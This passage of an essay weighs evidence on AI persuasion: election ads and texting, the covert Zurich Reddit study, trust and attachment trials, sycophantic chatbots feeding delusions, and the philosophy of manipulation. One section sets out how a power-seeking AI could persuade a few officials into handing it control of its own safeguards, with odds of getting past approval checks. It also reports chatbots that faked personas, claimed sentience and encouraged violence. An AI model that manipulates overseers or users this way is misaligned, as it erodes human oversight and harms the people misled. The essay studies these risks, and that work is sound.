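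Republicans and their allies produced more than 80% of the AI-generated ads, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Tadepalli puts their share of the spending at about 90%. Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that the Democrat James Talarico won in Texas even though he was one of the candidates opponents most often targeted with deepfakes. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

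These results are a poor test of AI persuasion. There was no control group, so nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads. The ads also differ from the persuaders in the experiments, because viewers could not reply to them and people may well have chosen the message, even though AI made the pictures. Such ads should work about as well as ordinary campaign ads, which have almost no effect.

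The midterms count against a very large Republican advantage from AI, but they would not have revealed an effect as small as the one-point shift in the eight-week experiment. Tadepalli argues that successful AI messaging should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans that the polls missed, but the polls instead underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. However, any ads that changed minds before the last polls would already have changed the polls, and a one-point effect after that could easily be hidden by a four-point error.

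AI text messaging is closer to what the experiments tested, because voters can reply. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns used it to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli, citing CBS, reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied. In Wisconsin, the group Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that its AI assistant had texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of a judicial candidate and that over 10,000, or about 1%, had responded.

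Vector Political, a firm that sells such messaging, gives a higher figure. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the firm says that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The partner also reports 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one per hundred texts. Both claims can be true if the firm texts each voter several times.

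Even excellent persuasion could not have made up for so few replies. If one in ten of the Wisconsin voters who replied had changed their vote, as in the Canadian and Polish experiments, the assistant would have gained about 1,000 votes from the 1.1 million people it texted. That could decide a very close race, but it would not have changed how the other 99.9% voted.

### Propaganda accounts, Grok and a Reddit forum

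Governments that run covert influence operations also have trouble finding an audience. OpenAI's first report on such operations, in 2024, described five that had used its models. Tadepalli points out that none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and today's models are much more capable, but better arguments would not have helped accounts that had no readers.

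Tadepalli's other example is hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. A watchdog called the Midas Project found them. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, which is a reasonable guess, but he offers no measurement.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments, according to Velez and colleagues. Grok had an enormous audience, but the claims were so out of place that users noticed almost immediately. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The incident shows that one edit can alter what a chatbot tells a huge number of people, but nobody measured whether any of them believed it. It is also unrepresentative of such edits, because a subtler change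 might never have made the news.

The best evidence that AI persuasion can work in ordinary life comes from a study by researchers at the University of Zurich. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, the researchers posted well over a thousand AI-written comments there without telling anyone. They reported in a draft that the AI's success rate was three to six times that of human commenters.

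The study was seriously unethical. The people the AI tried to persuade had not agreed to take part, and it invented personal histories, claiming to be, among others, a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers decided not to publish their results after the forum's moderators made the study public in April 2025.

Ethics aside, the evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. A delta records what someone says in public, and the researchers did not check whether the new opinion lasted. The human comparison included quick and careless replies as well as serious attempts, and not all the human commenters used invented trauma in their arguments. The forum's users had also asked strangers to argue with them, so the AI started with willing listeners. The study does suggest that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory who do not know they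 are talking to a machine, once they have chosen to listen.

### Whether attention will stay scarce

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold, and that both difficulties will limit AI for the foreseeable future, for good purposes as well as bad. Cheap AI could even make attention harder to get. When every campaign can write unlimited personal messages, each message competes with more of the others, and people may stop reading texts from strangers at all.

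Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for experiments probably do not hold their beliefs very strongly. But in the studies of conspiracy believers, the AI moved even people who considered the theory central to their worldview. His stronger point is that participants have agreed in advance to read long, detailed replies from a source they have little reason to distrust.

The best reply to Simon is that people have begun to bring their questions to AI on their own. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter used them daily. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who was torn over the mayoral primary and asked Claude what to do. No campaign had to win her attention first, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

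People still rarely ask chatbots how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. They add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that these people's views are the hardest to change.

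That may be true of people who want to argue about politics, but it does not describe the Los Angeles voter well. Someone who asks for a recommendation has usually not decided, and may ask because the race is obscure and the candidates belong to the same party. Campaign contact works best in contests like that, so a slanted assistant might have little effect on presidential elections but a considerable effect on primaries, judgeships and ballot measures. Its effect might be larger still outside politics, because people ask about purchases, health and work far more often than about candidates. A shortage of openings for persuasion protected people in the eight-week experiment, but it does not protect users who raise the subject themselves.

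Campaigns can try to influence these answers without controlling the assistant. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of what chatbots told voters about the Senate race in Georgia. The chatbots kept returning to Democrat Jon Ossoff's campaign pages, which were detailed and clearly labelled. Velez and colleagues did not test slanted sources, which they think could have larger effects than the ones they found. A voter who distrusts an advertisement may accept the same claim from an assistant that found it on the candidate's website.

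### Rival persuaders and AI advisers

If AI becomes a common source of advice, several AIs with different aims may compete to persuade the same person. Even if they were equally skilled, their effects might not cancel out. In the American voting experiment, the chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than they strengthened supporters. If those effects simply added up, a Trump voter who heard from both chatbots would end up a little closer to Harris, and a Harris voter a little closer to Trump. Both would be less sure of their choice, without anyone directing them to that result.

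Competition can also help people find the truth. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models argued for opposite answers to questions about a text that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, presumably because the model arguing for the true answer had better evidence. However, these questions had correct answers, and the judges could see which quotations from the text were genuine. A voter weighing one value against another has no such check. The judges also heard both sides in full, whereas in ordinary life one side may have a much larger budget or be the only one a person hears.

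An AI adviser that screens messages could supply the missing side. Suppose 10 of every 100 messages a person receives are misleading, and the adviser flags 90% of those and 10% of the honest ones. It would flag nine misleading messages and nine honest ones, so half of its warnings would be wrong, and the person might soon learn to ignore them. An adviser that explained its objections would be more useful than one that only flagged messages, because people could judge the objections for themselves. Brief lessons in AI literacy may also help. Velez and colleagues cite work by Reed Orchinik and David Rand in which one such lesson helped protect people against political persuasion by AI.

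The adviser must also act in the person's interest. It reads everything they receive and they consult it by choice, so it has the attention that campaigns, foreign governments and fake accounts struggle to get. Whoever controlled it could influence people's decisions by choosing which messages to question. Auditors could compare how it treats similar messages from different senders, but this comparison would be harder if its objections depended on years of private conversations with each user.

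## Long relationships with AI and attempts on chosen individuals

Most persuasion experiments have participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot for about ten minutes, then average the effect over all participants. That average could be small even if the same system had great influence over someone who had asked its advice every day for a year and no longer asked anyone else. It could also be small if the system strongly influenced a few people and hardly affected the rest, but a persuader that can choose its targets needs to influence only those few.

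### Whether good advice earns trust for bad advice

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI's record of good advice makes people accept its bad advice. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and the students learned the right answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation tested the effect of that record, using the question each student had been least sure of.

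After receiving four pieces of good advice from the model, 24 students heard it argue for a wrong answer. Their confidence shifted towards that answer by an average of 46 points. The average shift was 45 points among all students with the helpful model, including those who heard it argue for the right answer, so a good record seems to have made the model as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones. However, 24 students is a small sample, and people are easiest to move on questions where they have little idea of the answer.

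Across the four experiments, people who received feedback went along with a model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, people could not tell the two models apart, and the one that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. People mostly trusted the model from the beginning and stopped only when they saw it make mistakes.

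Long experience therefore protects people if they learn how the advice turned out. The pharmacist can count ordering errors. An executive who asks an AI whether to buy a rival company may never learn what would have happened otherwise, and could take bad advice for years without noticing.

### What a few weeks of use change

The longer trials mostly measure attachment and reliance. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that people who used it more ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so growing loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without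 a chatbot. Most participants were not very emotionally dependent, and the average score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of causation, because the researchers varied the AI's behaviour at random. They adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

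At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, depended more on the topic than on warmth. It was nearly 9 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed politics, and this gap also widened.

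One result comes close to showing persuasion through long contact with AI. After a month with a warm version of an AI, people's belief that AI is really conscious was about 5 points stronger. In a parallel trial, people who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later. The warm versions imitated emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, so they repeatedly gave people apparent evidence that AI is conscious without arguing for it.

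Personal information about the user made little difference. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, thought it more competent and became more willing to take its advice.

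On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions, perhaps because it is unsettling when a stranger seems to know you. In a task at the end, people whose chatbot remembered them accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. This fits the small effect of personal information in the British political experiments. Repeated use alone may build trust, but the trial had no group that used no AI, so people's answers may have drifted for other reasons.

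Relying on an AI matters more if it replaces people who might disagree with it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either used no AI or discussed personal matters for three weeks with one that was sycophantic (agreeing with users and affirming their views), neutral or challenging. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Compared with people who had the neutral AI, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people as before.

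These changes are small, but many people hear opposing views from friends and family. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 55% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. An AI company that gives users the style they choose may therefore unintentionally weaken the protection that friends and family provide.

None of these trials tested whether weeks of trust help an AI move someone to a position it has picked. The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues did assign a position, but its assistant mostly mentioned the subject in passing. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides records of 770 Italians who each argued with one model about one subject once a week for four weeks. Researchers can use these records to study whether people report more change as the weeks pass. The records would be less useful for measuring steering, because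 the study had no comparison group that didn't talk with an AI, and the models were instructed to point out fallacies and stay on the subject, not to win people over to a set view.

### Influence without instructions to persuade

An assistant can influence people without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations in which a language model played the user and one of five models replied. The opening questions came from Reddit forums on subjects such as politics and mental health. When the replying models had no instruction to persuade, all but three of their 7,657 replies contained at least one technique from a list of 40, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same Reddit posts.

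The result is less sinister than it sounds, because the techniques counted include appeals to logic and encouragement, and almost any helpful answer gives reasons or encourages someone. Appeals to logic were the most common technique, appearing in 69% of the AI replies. The audit had no real users, so it could not measure whether these replies change minds.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. The models flagged conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.08%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Signs of actual distortion appeared in fewer conversations, 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users, for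 example, sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it.

The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a decision a month later may not go back and tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues could also see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed influence that builds up over a year of separate chats. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

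In most of the worrying conversations about beliefs, the user arrived with a suspicion and asked Claude to confirm it. Claude agreed, often emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Claude rarely invented claims outright. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average.

### Delusions and attachment

The same pattern is most extreme when chatbot use accompanies delusions, false beliefs that people hold whatever the evidence. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. About one time in three, the chatbot responded with encouragement when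 someone confided thoughts of violence. Conversations ran much longer after the user or the chatbot had expressed love or friendship.

One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide, fell in love with the chatbot and died by suicide while messaging it. Another moved from supposed discoveries in physics to writing as a prophet and trying to found a church. *DelusionEval* (2026) used current chatbots to continue conversations from 18 people who had been through such spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in many of the same ways.

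Nobody knows how common this is. Moore and colleagues found their participants partly through a support group and news stories, and left out chats without signs of delusion. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of 800 million people. But that figure includes people who show signs for any reason, and many people in any group of 800 million would have psychosis. Moore and colleagues also cite a search of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful.

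Cause is just as hard to establish. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that no reported case has shown that a chatbot caused a delusion. The review separates cases in which AI may worsen an existing illness from those in which it may set off something new in a healthy person. The second kind has some support from press reports, including one about a 47-year-old man with no known history of mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking with a chatbot.

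Clinical cases tend to have several possible causes. One patient whom Augustin and colleagues describe relapsed after returning to the chatbot, but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medicine. The patient's risk factors included lack of sleep, drug use and a family history of psychosis. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They judged the chatbot to be one of several contributing factors, but not the primary one.

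Attachment is far more common than delusion and usually less harmful. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. The company restored the old model for paying customers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. The protesters were a self-selected minority, but milder attachment also appears in ordinary samples. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation.

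### Harm without a target

The GPT-4o protests changed a company's decision for a while, and the chat logs show people doing terrible things after months with a chatbot. These cases don't prove that AI can already make people do anything, because steering requires a persuader with an aim. There is no sign that anybody chose these outcomes, which included a church for one person and a conspiracy for another.

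A sycophantic AI does nearly the opposite of steering, because where its users end up depends largely on where they started. If the pharmacist already distrusted the ordering system and asked a sycophantic assistant about it, the assistant would tell her she was right to refuse. An AI trying to get her to approve would have to disagree with her at some point, and it might then lose the goodwill it had earned by agreeing.

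The cases still matter for steering because they show how much some people will trust a machine. A system with an aim could be agreeable and useful for a year, then rely on the trust it had built when making one request. The small experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that such a request could work when the listener is unsure. Nobody has tried this after months of contact, on a decision the listener cares about.

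### Persuading a few powerful people

An AI that sought power would not have to win over the public. The argument for concentrating on a few people goes roughly like this:

1. A small number of executives and officials can authorise steps that would be hard to reverse, such as giving an AI control of its own safeguards.
2. Some of them already use AI at work, so getting their attention is not a problem. Sharma and colleagues mention that British members of parliament appear to use it to help write speeches.
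3. A persuader can put thousands of hours into studying one official, which no campaign could afford to do for one voter.
4. It can try whoever seems most receptive, at the moment when they seem most receptive, and it may need only one of them.

Hitler's appointment as chancellor gives the argument some support. The heads of AI companies may also be unusually easy to persuade that their own systems are safe. They have staked their careers on AI going well, and people like to think well of what they have made, so a little persuasion might be enough, as with the nearly undecided judge.

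However, an executive who needs only a slight push might have approved anyway. In that case the AI resembles the lobbyist with a popular proposal, and the main danger comes from the executive's own bias. A company could reduce that danger by giving the decision to someone with less at stake.

There is also very little evidence about how powerful people respond, because the experiments used students, online volunteers and ordinary voters. Senior officials deal with lobbyists every week, which may have made them warier, but they may also be used to flattery and confident in their own judgement. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with success and that people who enjoy thinking hard resisted best, and either finding could apply to a minister.

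The strongest reply to the argument is that powerful people rarely act alone. A minister's order passes through lawyers and civil servants, and an executive's through engineers and a board. Some of them will ask where the idea came from. If a decision takes months, the persuader has to keep its target convinced for that long, and the effect of a single conversation mostly fades by then. Organisations also learn from manipulation they discover. The reply is weakest for irreversible steps that one person can take in an afternoon.

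### Twenty attempts

Suppose an AI approaches 20 officials, any one of whom could grant a request, and has a 5% chance of persuading each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one agrees is about 64%. With 90 officials, the chance that at least one agrees would be about 99%.

Each official is still 95% likely to refuse. If none of them would have granted the request unprompted, the AI's aim raises any one person's chance of approving by 5 percentage points and the organisation's by 64. It can be nearly certain that someone will be persuaded even when no particular person's choice is close to settled, though this may not reassure the organisation.

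The result in this example depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that the AI has a one in ten chance of finding a message that wins over half the officials, and otherwise wins over nobody. Each official still has a 5% chance of being won over, but the chance of winning over at least one falls from 64% to 10%. Repeated requests to the same person are even less likely to be independent, because someone who has refused 19 times may be worn down or may have stopped reading the messages.

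Ordinary precautions also change the result. Every row in the table starts from the same 5% chance of persuading an official who has not heard from anyone else.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Any one official can approve | 64% |
| A colleague talks half of the persuaded officials out of it | 40% |
| After each refusal, there is a 20% chance of a warning that stops all later attempts | 21% |
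| Each attempt needs approval from three officials, who decide independently | 0.25% |
| Each attempt needs three approvals, but once the first official agrees, the second and third each have a 50% chance of agreeing | 22% |

With the warning, the AI would have only about a 21% chance of ever succeeding, however many people it tried. This limit holds only if the AI approaches people one at a time. If it writes to all 20 on the same morning and they can act immediately, the warning comes too late and the chance returns to 64%.

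Requiring three approvals is by far the strongest protection in the table, and the last row shows how easily an organisation can lose it. Approvers often sign because a respected colleague has already signed. They may also ask the same AI assistant for a second opinion. If that assistant or a copy of it made the request, the three signatures may reflect little more than one source of advice.

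## Whether a reliably persuaded person still chooses

If an AI could persuade 990 of 1,000 hospital pharmacists either to approve a proposal or to refuse it, depending on its goal, each pharmacist would still read the proposal, think about it and decide whether to sign. A hospital wants that signature both to make somebody answerable for the decision and to stop bad proposals. The pharmacist might remain responsible for her signature even if it no longer protected anyone from a bad proposal.

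### Responding to reasons

Reliable influence does not always seem to take a choice away. A doctor who shows a patient an X-ray of a broken leg can be almost certain that the patient will accept a cast, and the patient still chooses it. This suggests that whether a persuaded person still chooses depends on how the influence works.

Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, develop this idea. They call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has it when her action comes from a mechanism that is her own and that responds moderately well to reasons. A mechanism here is whatever process produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation. It is her own, roughly, if she has come to see herself as a fair target of praise and blame when she acts from it. To test whether it responds to reasons, keep the process the same and imagine that the reasons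 were different:

- **Receptivity:** She would recognise good reasons to act differently, in a pattern that others could understand, and some of those reasons would be moral ones.
- **Reactivity:** In at least one such situation, she would act on them.

Guidance control does not require that she could have chosen otherwise. In a kind of example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist secretly monitors a man's brain and will force a certain choice if the man is not about to make it. The man makes that choice on his own, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Many philosophers judge the man responsible even though he could not have chosen anything else.

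If the drug-ordering system has an excellent record and reports it accurately, a pharmacist who approves has guidance control as long as a bad record would have led her to refuse, even though anyone could have predicted her answer.

The case is harder when the evidence is mixed. Suppose there are twenty true points in favour of a system's proposal and twenty against, and the system shows a person whichever twenty suit its aim. She weighs them competently and approves, but she would have refused if she had seen the other twenty. Her deliberation responds to reasons, but her answer depends on the system's aim, because that aim determines which reasons she sees. If the proposal were somewhat worse, the system could still find twenty points in its favour, and she would still approve.

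Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns the process that leads to her decision, so she probably passes it. The test is also easy to pass, because reactivity requires only one imaginable situation in which she would refuse. That low bar makes sense for judging blame, since people who give in to temptation are usually still responsible. She might have a separate excuse here, because she could not have known what the system left out. But she could pass the test and still, 99% of the time, give the answer the system steered her toward, so passing is little evidence that she is a useful check.

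### Pereboom's four cases

The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues that someone can reason normally and still not be responsible for what they do. He is arguing against compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if earlier causes fully determine their actions. He means responsibility in a strong sense, in which a person deserves blame just for knowingly doing wrong, whether or not the blame does any good.

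The *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* presents his argument through four versions of one murder. In each, Professor Plum decides to kill White for personal gain. The decision is in character, his desire to kill is not irresistible, and he wants to act on it. He would have decided differently if he had expected much worse consequences for himself, so he also meets Fischer and Ravizza's condition about reasons.

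1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason. This makes his reasoning strongly selfish and leads inevitably to his decision, which he would not otherwise have made.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life, so that he later reasons selfishly and makes the same decision.
3. Plum's community trains him to reason in this way before he is old enough to resist.
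4. Plum grows up normally, in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

Pereboom expects people to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next affects Plum's responsibility. It should not matter whether the neuroscientists acted a few seconds before the decision or forty years before. The fourth case has no manipulator, but that should not matter either, because Plum would be no more responsible in the first two cases if a machine that nobody had designed did the neuroscientists' work. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and he thinks the best explanation for all four is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

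A steered pharmacist resembles Plum because somebody else has arranged what her normal reasoning will conclude, but the means are milder. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) distinguishes everyday manipulation, such as guilt trips, from the "global" kind in these thought experiments, which reprograms most of a person's mind. The pharmacist can also ask a colleague, which would not help Plum with the button.

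It makes little difference that steering would succeed only 99% of the time. De Marco and Cyr describe manipulation cases in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* in which the victim has a small random chance of falling unconscious just before deciding. The manipulation no longer guarantees the decision, but the victim still does not seem responsible for it.

But if Pereboom is right, his argument does not show that AI steering is special, because nobody in a deterministic world would deserve blame in his sense, whether or not an AI had steered them. Anyone who thinks steering takes away something people normally have must find a relevant difference between a steerer and an ordinary cause.

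### Replies to Pereboom

Some compatibilists accept that Plum is responsible even in the first case. McKenna (2014) defends this "hard-line" reply in *Resisting the manipulation argument*. He starts from the ordinary Plum of the fourth case and reasons back to the first. An open-minded person should not yet be sure that the ordinary Plum lacks responsibility. If the cases do not differ in any relevant way, that person should not be sure about the Plum with the button either. McKenna also points to new parents and religious converts, whose values can change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled.

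Pereboom answers that an undecided person should stay open to new considerations, and that the button case is such a consideration. We cannot settle this by logic alone, because if two cases do not differ, a judgement about either applies to the other. It is better to start from whichever case we are surer about, but people differ about which case that is.

"Soft-line" replies deny that the cases are alike. On one version, manipulation removes responsibility when it bypasses a person's ability to examine and revise her own values. In an example from Alfred Mele, Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until a team of psychologists replaces her values with a killer's while she sleeps. The next day she murders a neighbour. Sally never had a chance to assess her new values, whereas an ordinary killer may have spent years cultivating his.

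This explains Sally's case but not another of Mele's. The goddess Diana creates a fertilised egg, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will perform a certain act thirty years later. Many people think that Ernie is not fully responsible for the act, yet his abilities develop in the usual way and nothing bypasses them. Pereboom's second case raises the same difficulty. Fischer replies that Plum's reasoning is his own in that case but not in the first. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom answers that it seems about as much Plum's own in both.

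Other soft-line replies focus on the manipulator. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) examines several, including one by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias that applies particularly well to steering. Deery and Nahmias think an action's source is the cause most firmly connected to it, meaning the one that would still produce it if circumstances changed. Suppose Ernie has decided to steal something when his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars. He might be so proud that he forgets to steal it. Diana would have foreseen the text and made a slightly different egg so that he would still steal it. The theft is therefore more firmly connected to her decision than to his. Ordinary people usually have nothing like Diana in their past. A steerer is like her because, unlike an unhappy childhood, it can adjust to a colleague's warning.

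De Marco and Cyr object with the case of a beginner surgeon whose first operation turns a kind person into a murderer. He intended this result but succeeded only by luck, and he fails badly when he tries the operation on other people soon afterwards. His intention is not firmly connected to the murder, yet the person he operated on seems as blameless as Sally. So a firm connection explains what sets reliable steering apart, but it can't be the only thing that excuses people.

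Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, add that manipulators like Diana seem to rely on perfect prediction, which determinism does not make possible. De Marco and Cyr reply that people can control each other without predicting everything. An AI could do the same, as long as it was right nearly all the time.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) instead trace the wrong to concealment. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A pharmacist who recognises a sales pitch can discount it, but she cannot examine an influence she has no way of noticing. This would explain why hidden influence can wrong people even when it benefits them, since they never get to decide whether to go along with it.

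Noggle objects that much manipulation happens openly. People usually notice when somebody is nagging them or making them feel guilty. Some philosophers answer that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the reason for it.

Being open about persuasion may also do little to weaken it. When Costello and colleagues told conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds, the conversations worked nearly as well as they did without the warning. From a notice that the ordering system is seeking approval, the pharmacist would learn its motive but not which twenty points she had not seen. Hiddenness does seem to be a large part of what is wrong in that case, if it includes what a persuader leaves out.

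Noggle also describes two compatible views. Sarah Buss denies that manipulation takes away a person's choice, because a manipulator usually relies on the victim to make one. Massimo Renzo thinks this reliance is the problem, because the manipulator uses the victim's reasoning for the manipulator's ends. The ordering system depends on the pharmacist to weigh its twenty points sensibly, so she makes a real choice while the system uses her ability to choose as a tool.

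### The predictive adviser

So far the AI has aimed for a particular answer, but suppose an adviser aims only to inform and can predict how each person will respond to any wording. It could truthfully write that the ordering system gets 990 of every 1,000 orders right, or that it gets 10 of every 1,000 wrong. Both are fair summaries. If the adviser knows that one pharmacist will approve after reading the first and refuse after reading the second, its choice of sentence will determine her decision.

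The adviser's power here depends on how many people are so easily moved. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pharmacists would approve after any fair presentation, 500 would refuse after any, and the other 200 would approve or refuse depending on the wording. The adviser could then produce anything from 300 to 500 approvals. It decides the outcome for each of those 200 pharmacists and has no power over the other 800.

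Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how somebody presents a choice, point out that every choice has to be presented somehow. A surgeon must describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and if she gives both, one must come first. Noggle answers that passengers on a crowded underground train cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for the interview. Similarly, having to use some wording does not make it fair to choose the wording that gets you your way.

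But the predictive adviser is not trying to bring about a particular choice. Noggle discusses a similar puzzle about software that tests many designs and keeps whichever changes behaviour most, without intending anything as a person would. Some philosophers would call this manipulation only in a looser sense, and others would blame the designers if they were careless. The adviser still has to write something, and each obvious policy for choosing what to write has a flaw.

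The adviser could choose its wording by coin toss, which would give about 400 approvals whatever the adviser wanted. But the 200 pharmacists' decisions would then depend on the coin, which is no more responsive to reasons than a schemer is. The adviser would also still decide which wordings to choose between, and if nine out of ten favoured approval, a random pick would give about 480 approvals. Choosing at random would also be reckless if the adviser knew that one wording would lead to a disastrous mistake.

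The adviser could work out what each pharmacist would decide on reflection, with all the facts and plenty of time, then choose the wording that leads her there. This would probably give the best decisions if the adviser were accurate and well-meaning. However, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* discusses how reflection can lead to different conclusions depending on the path it takes. If a pharmacist would end up in favour after considering staff shortages first, but against after considering patient safety first, the adviser has no single answer to find and must again choose for her. Even if there is a single answer, she can't easily check that the adviser found it. Renzo would object that the adviser still imposes an end on her, even if that end is that she gets what she wants.

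Showing several framings, such as the successes and the errors side by side, should help people who react to only one of them. The adviser still chooses which framings to include and which comes first, and it can predict the effect of each arrangement, but that effect may be much smaller. If the order would still sway only 40 pharmacists, the adviser could change the total by at most 40 approvals instead of 200.

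The adviser could also stay silent, but it can predict what each pharmacist will do without advice, so silence is one more option with a known result. If a pharmacist is about to approve a dangerous proposal and only the adviser knows why it is dangerous, saying nothing determines her choice as surely as a misleading sentence would. Silence makes more sense when she can get the same facts from somebody else.

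The pharmacist could avoid some of this by setting the format herself, before she knows what any proposal contains. She might insist on seeing the number of errors first, then the successes, then the three strongest objections. The adviser would still choose the objections, but it could no longer tailor the format to each person.

### Whether prediction replaces the person

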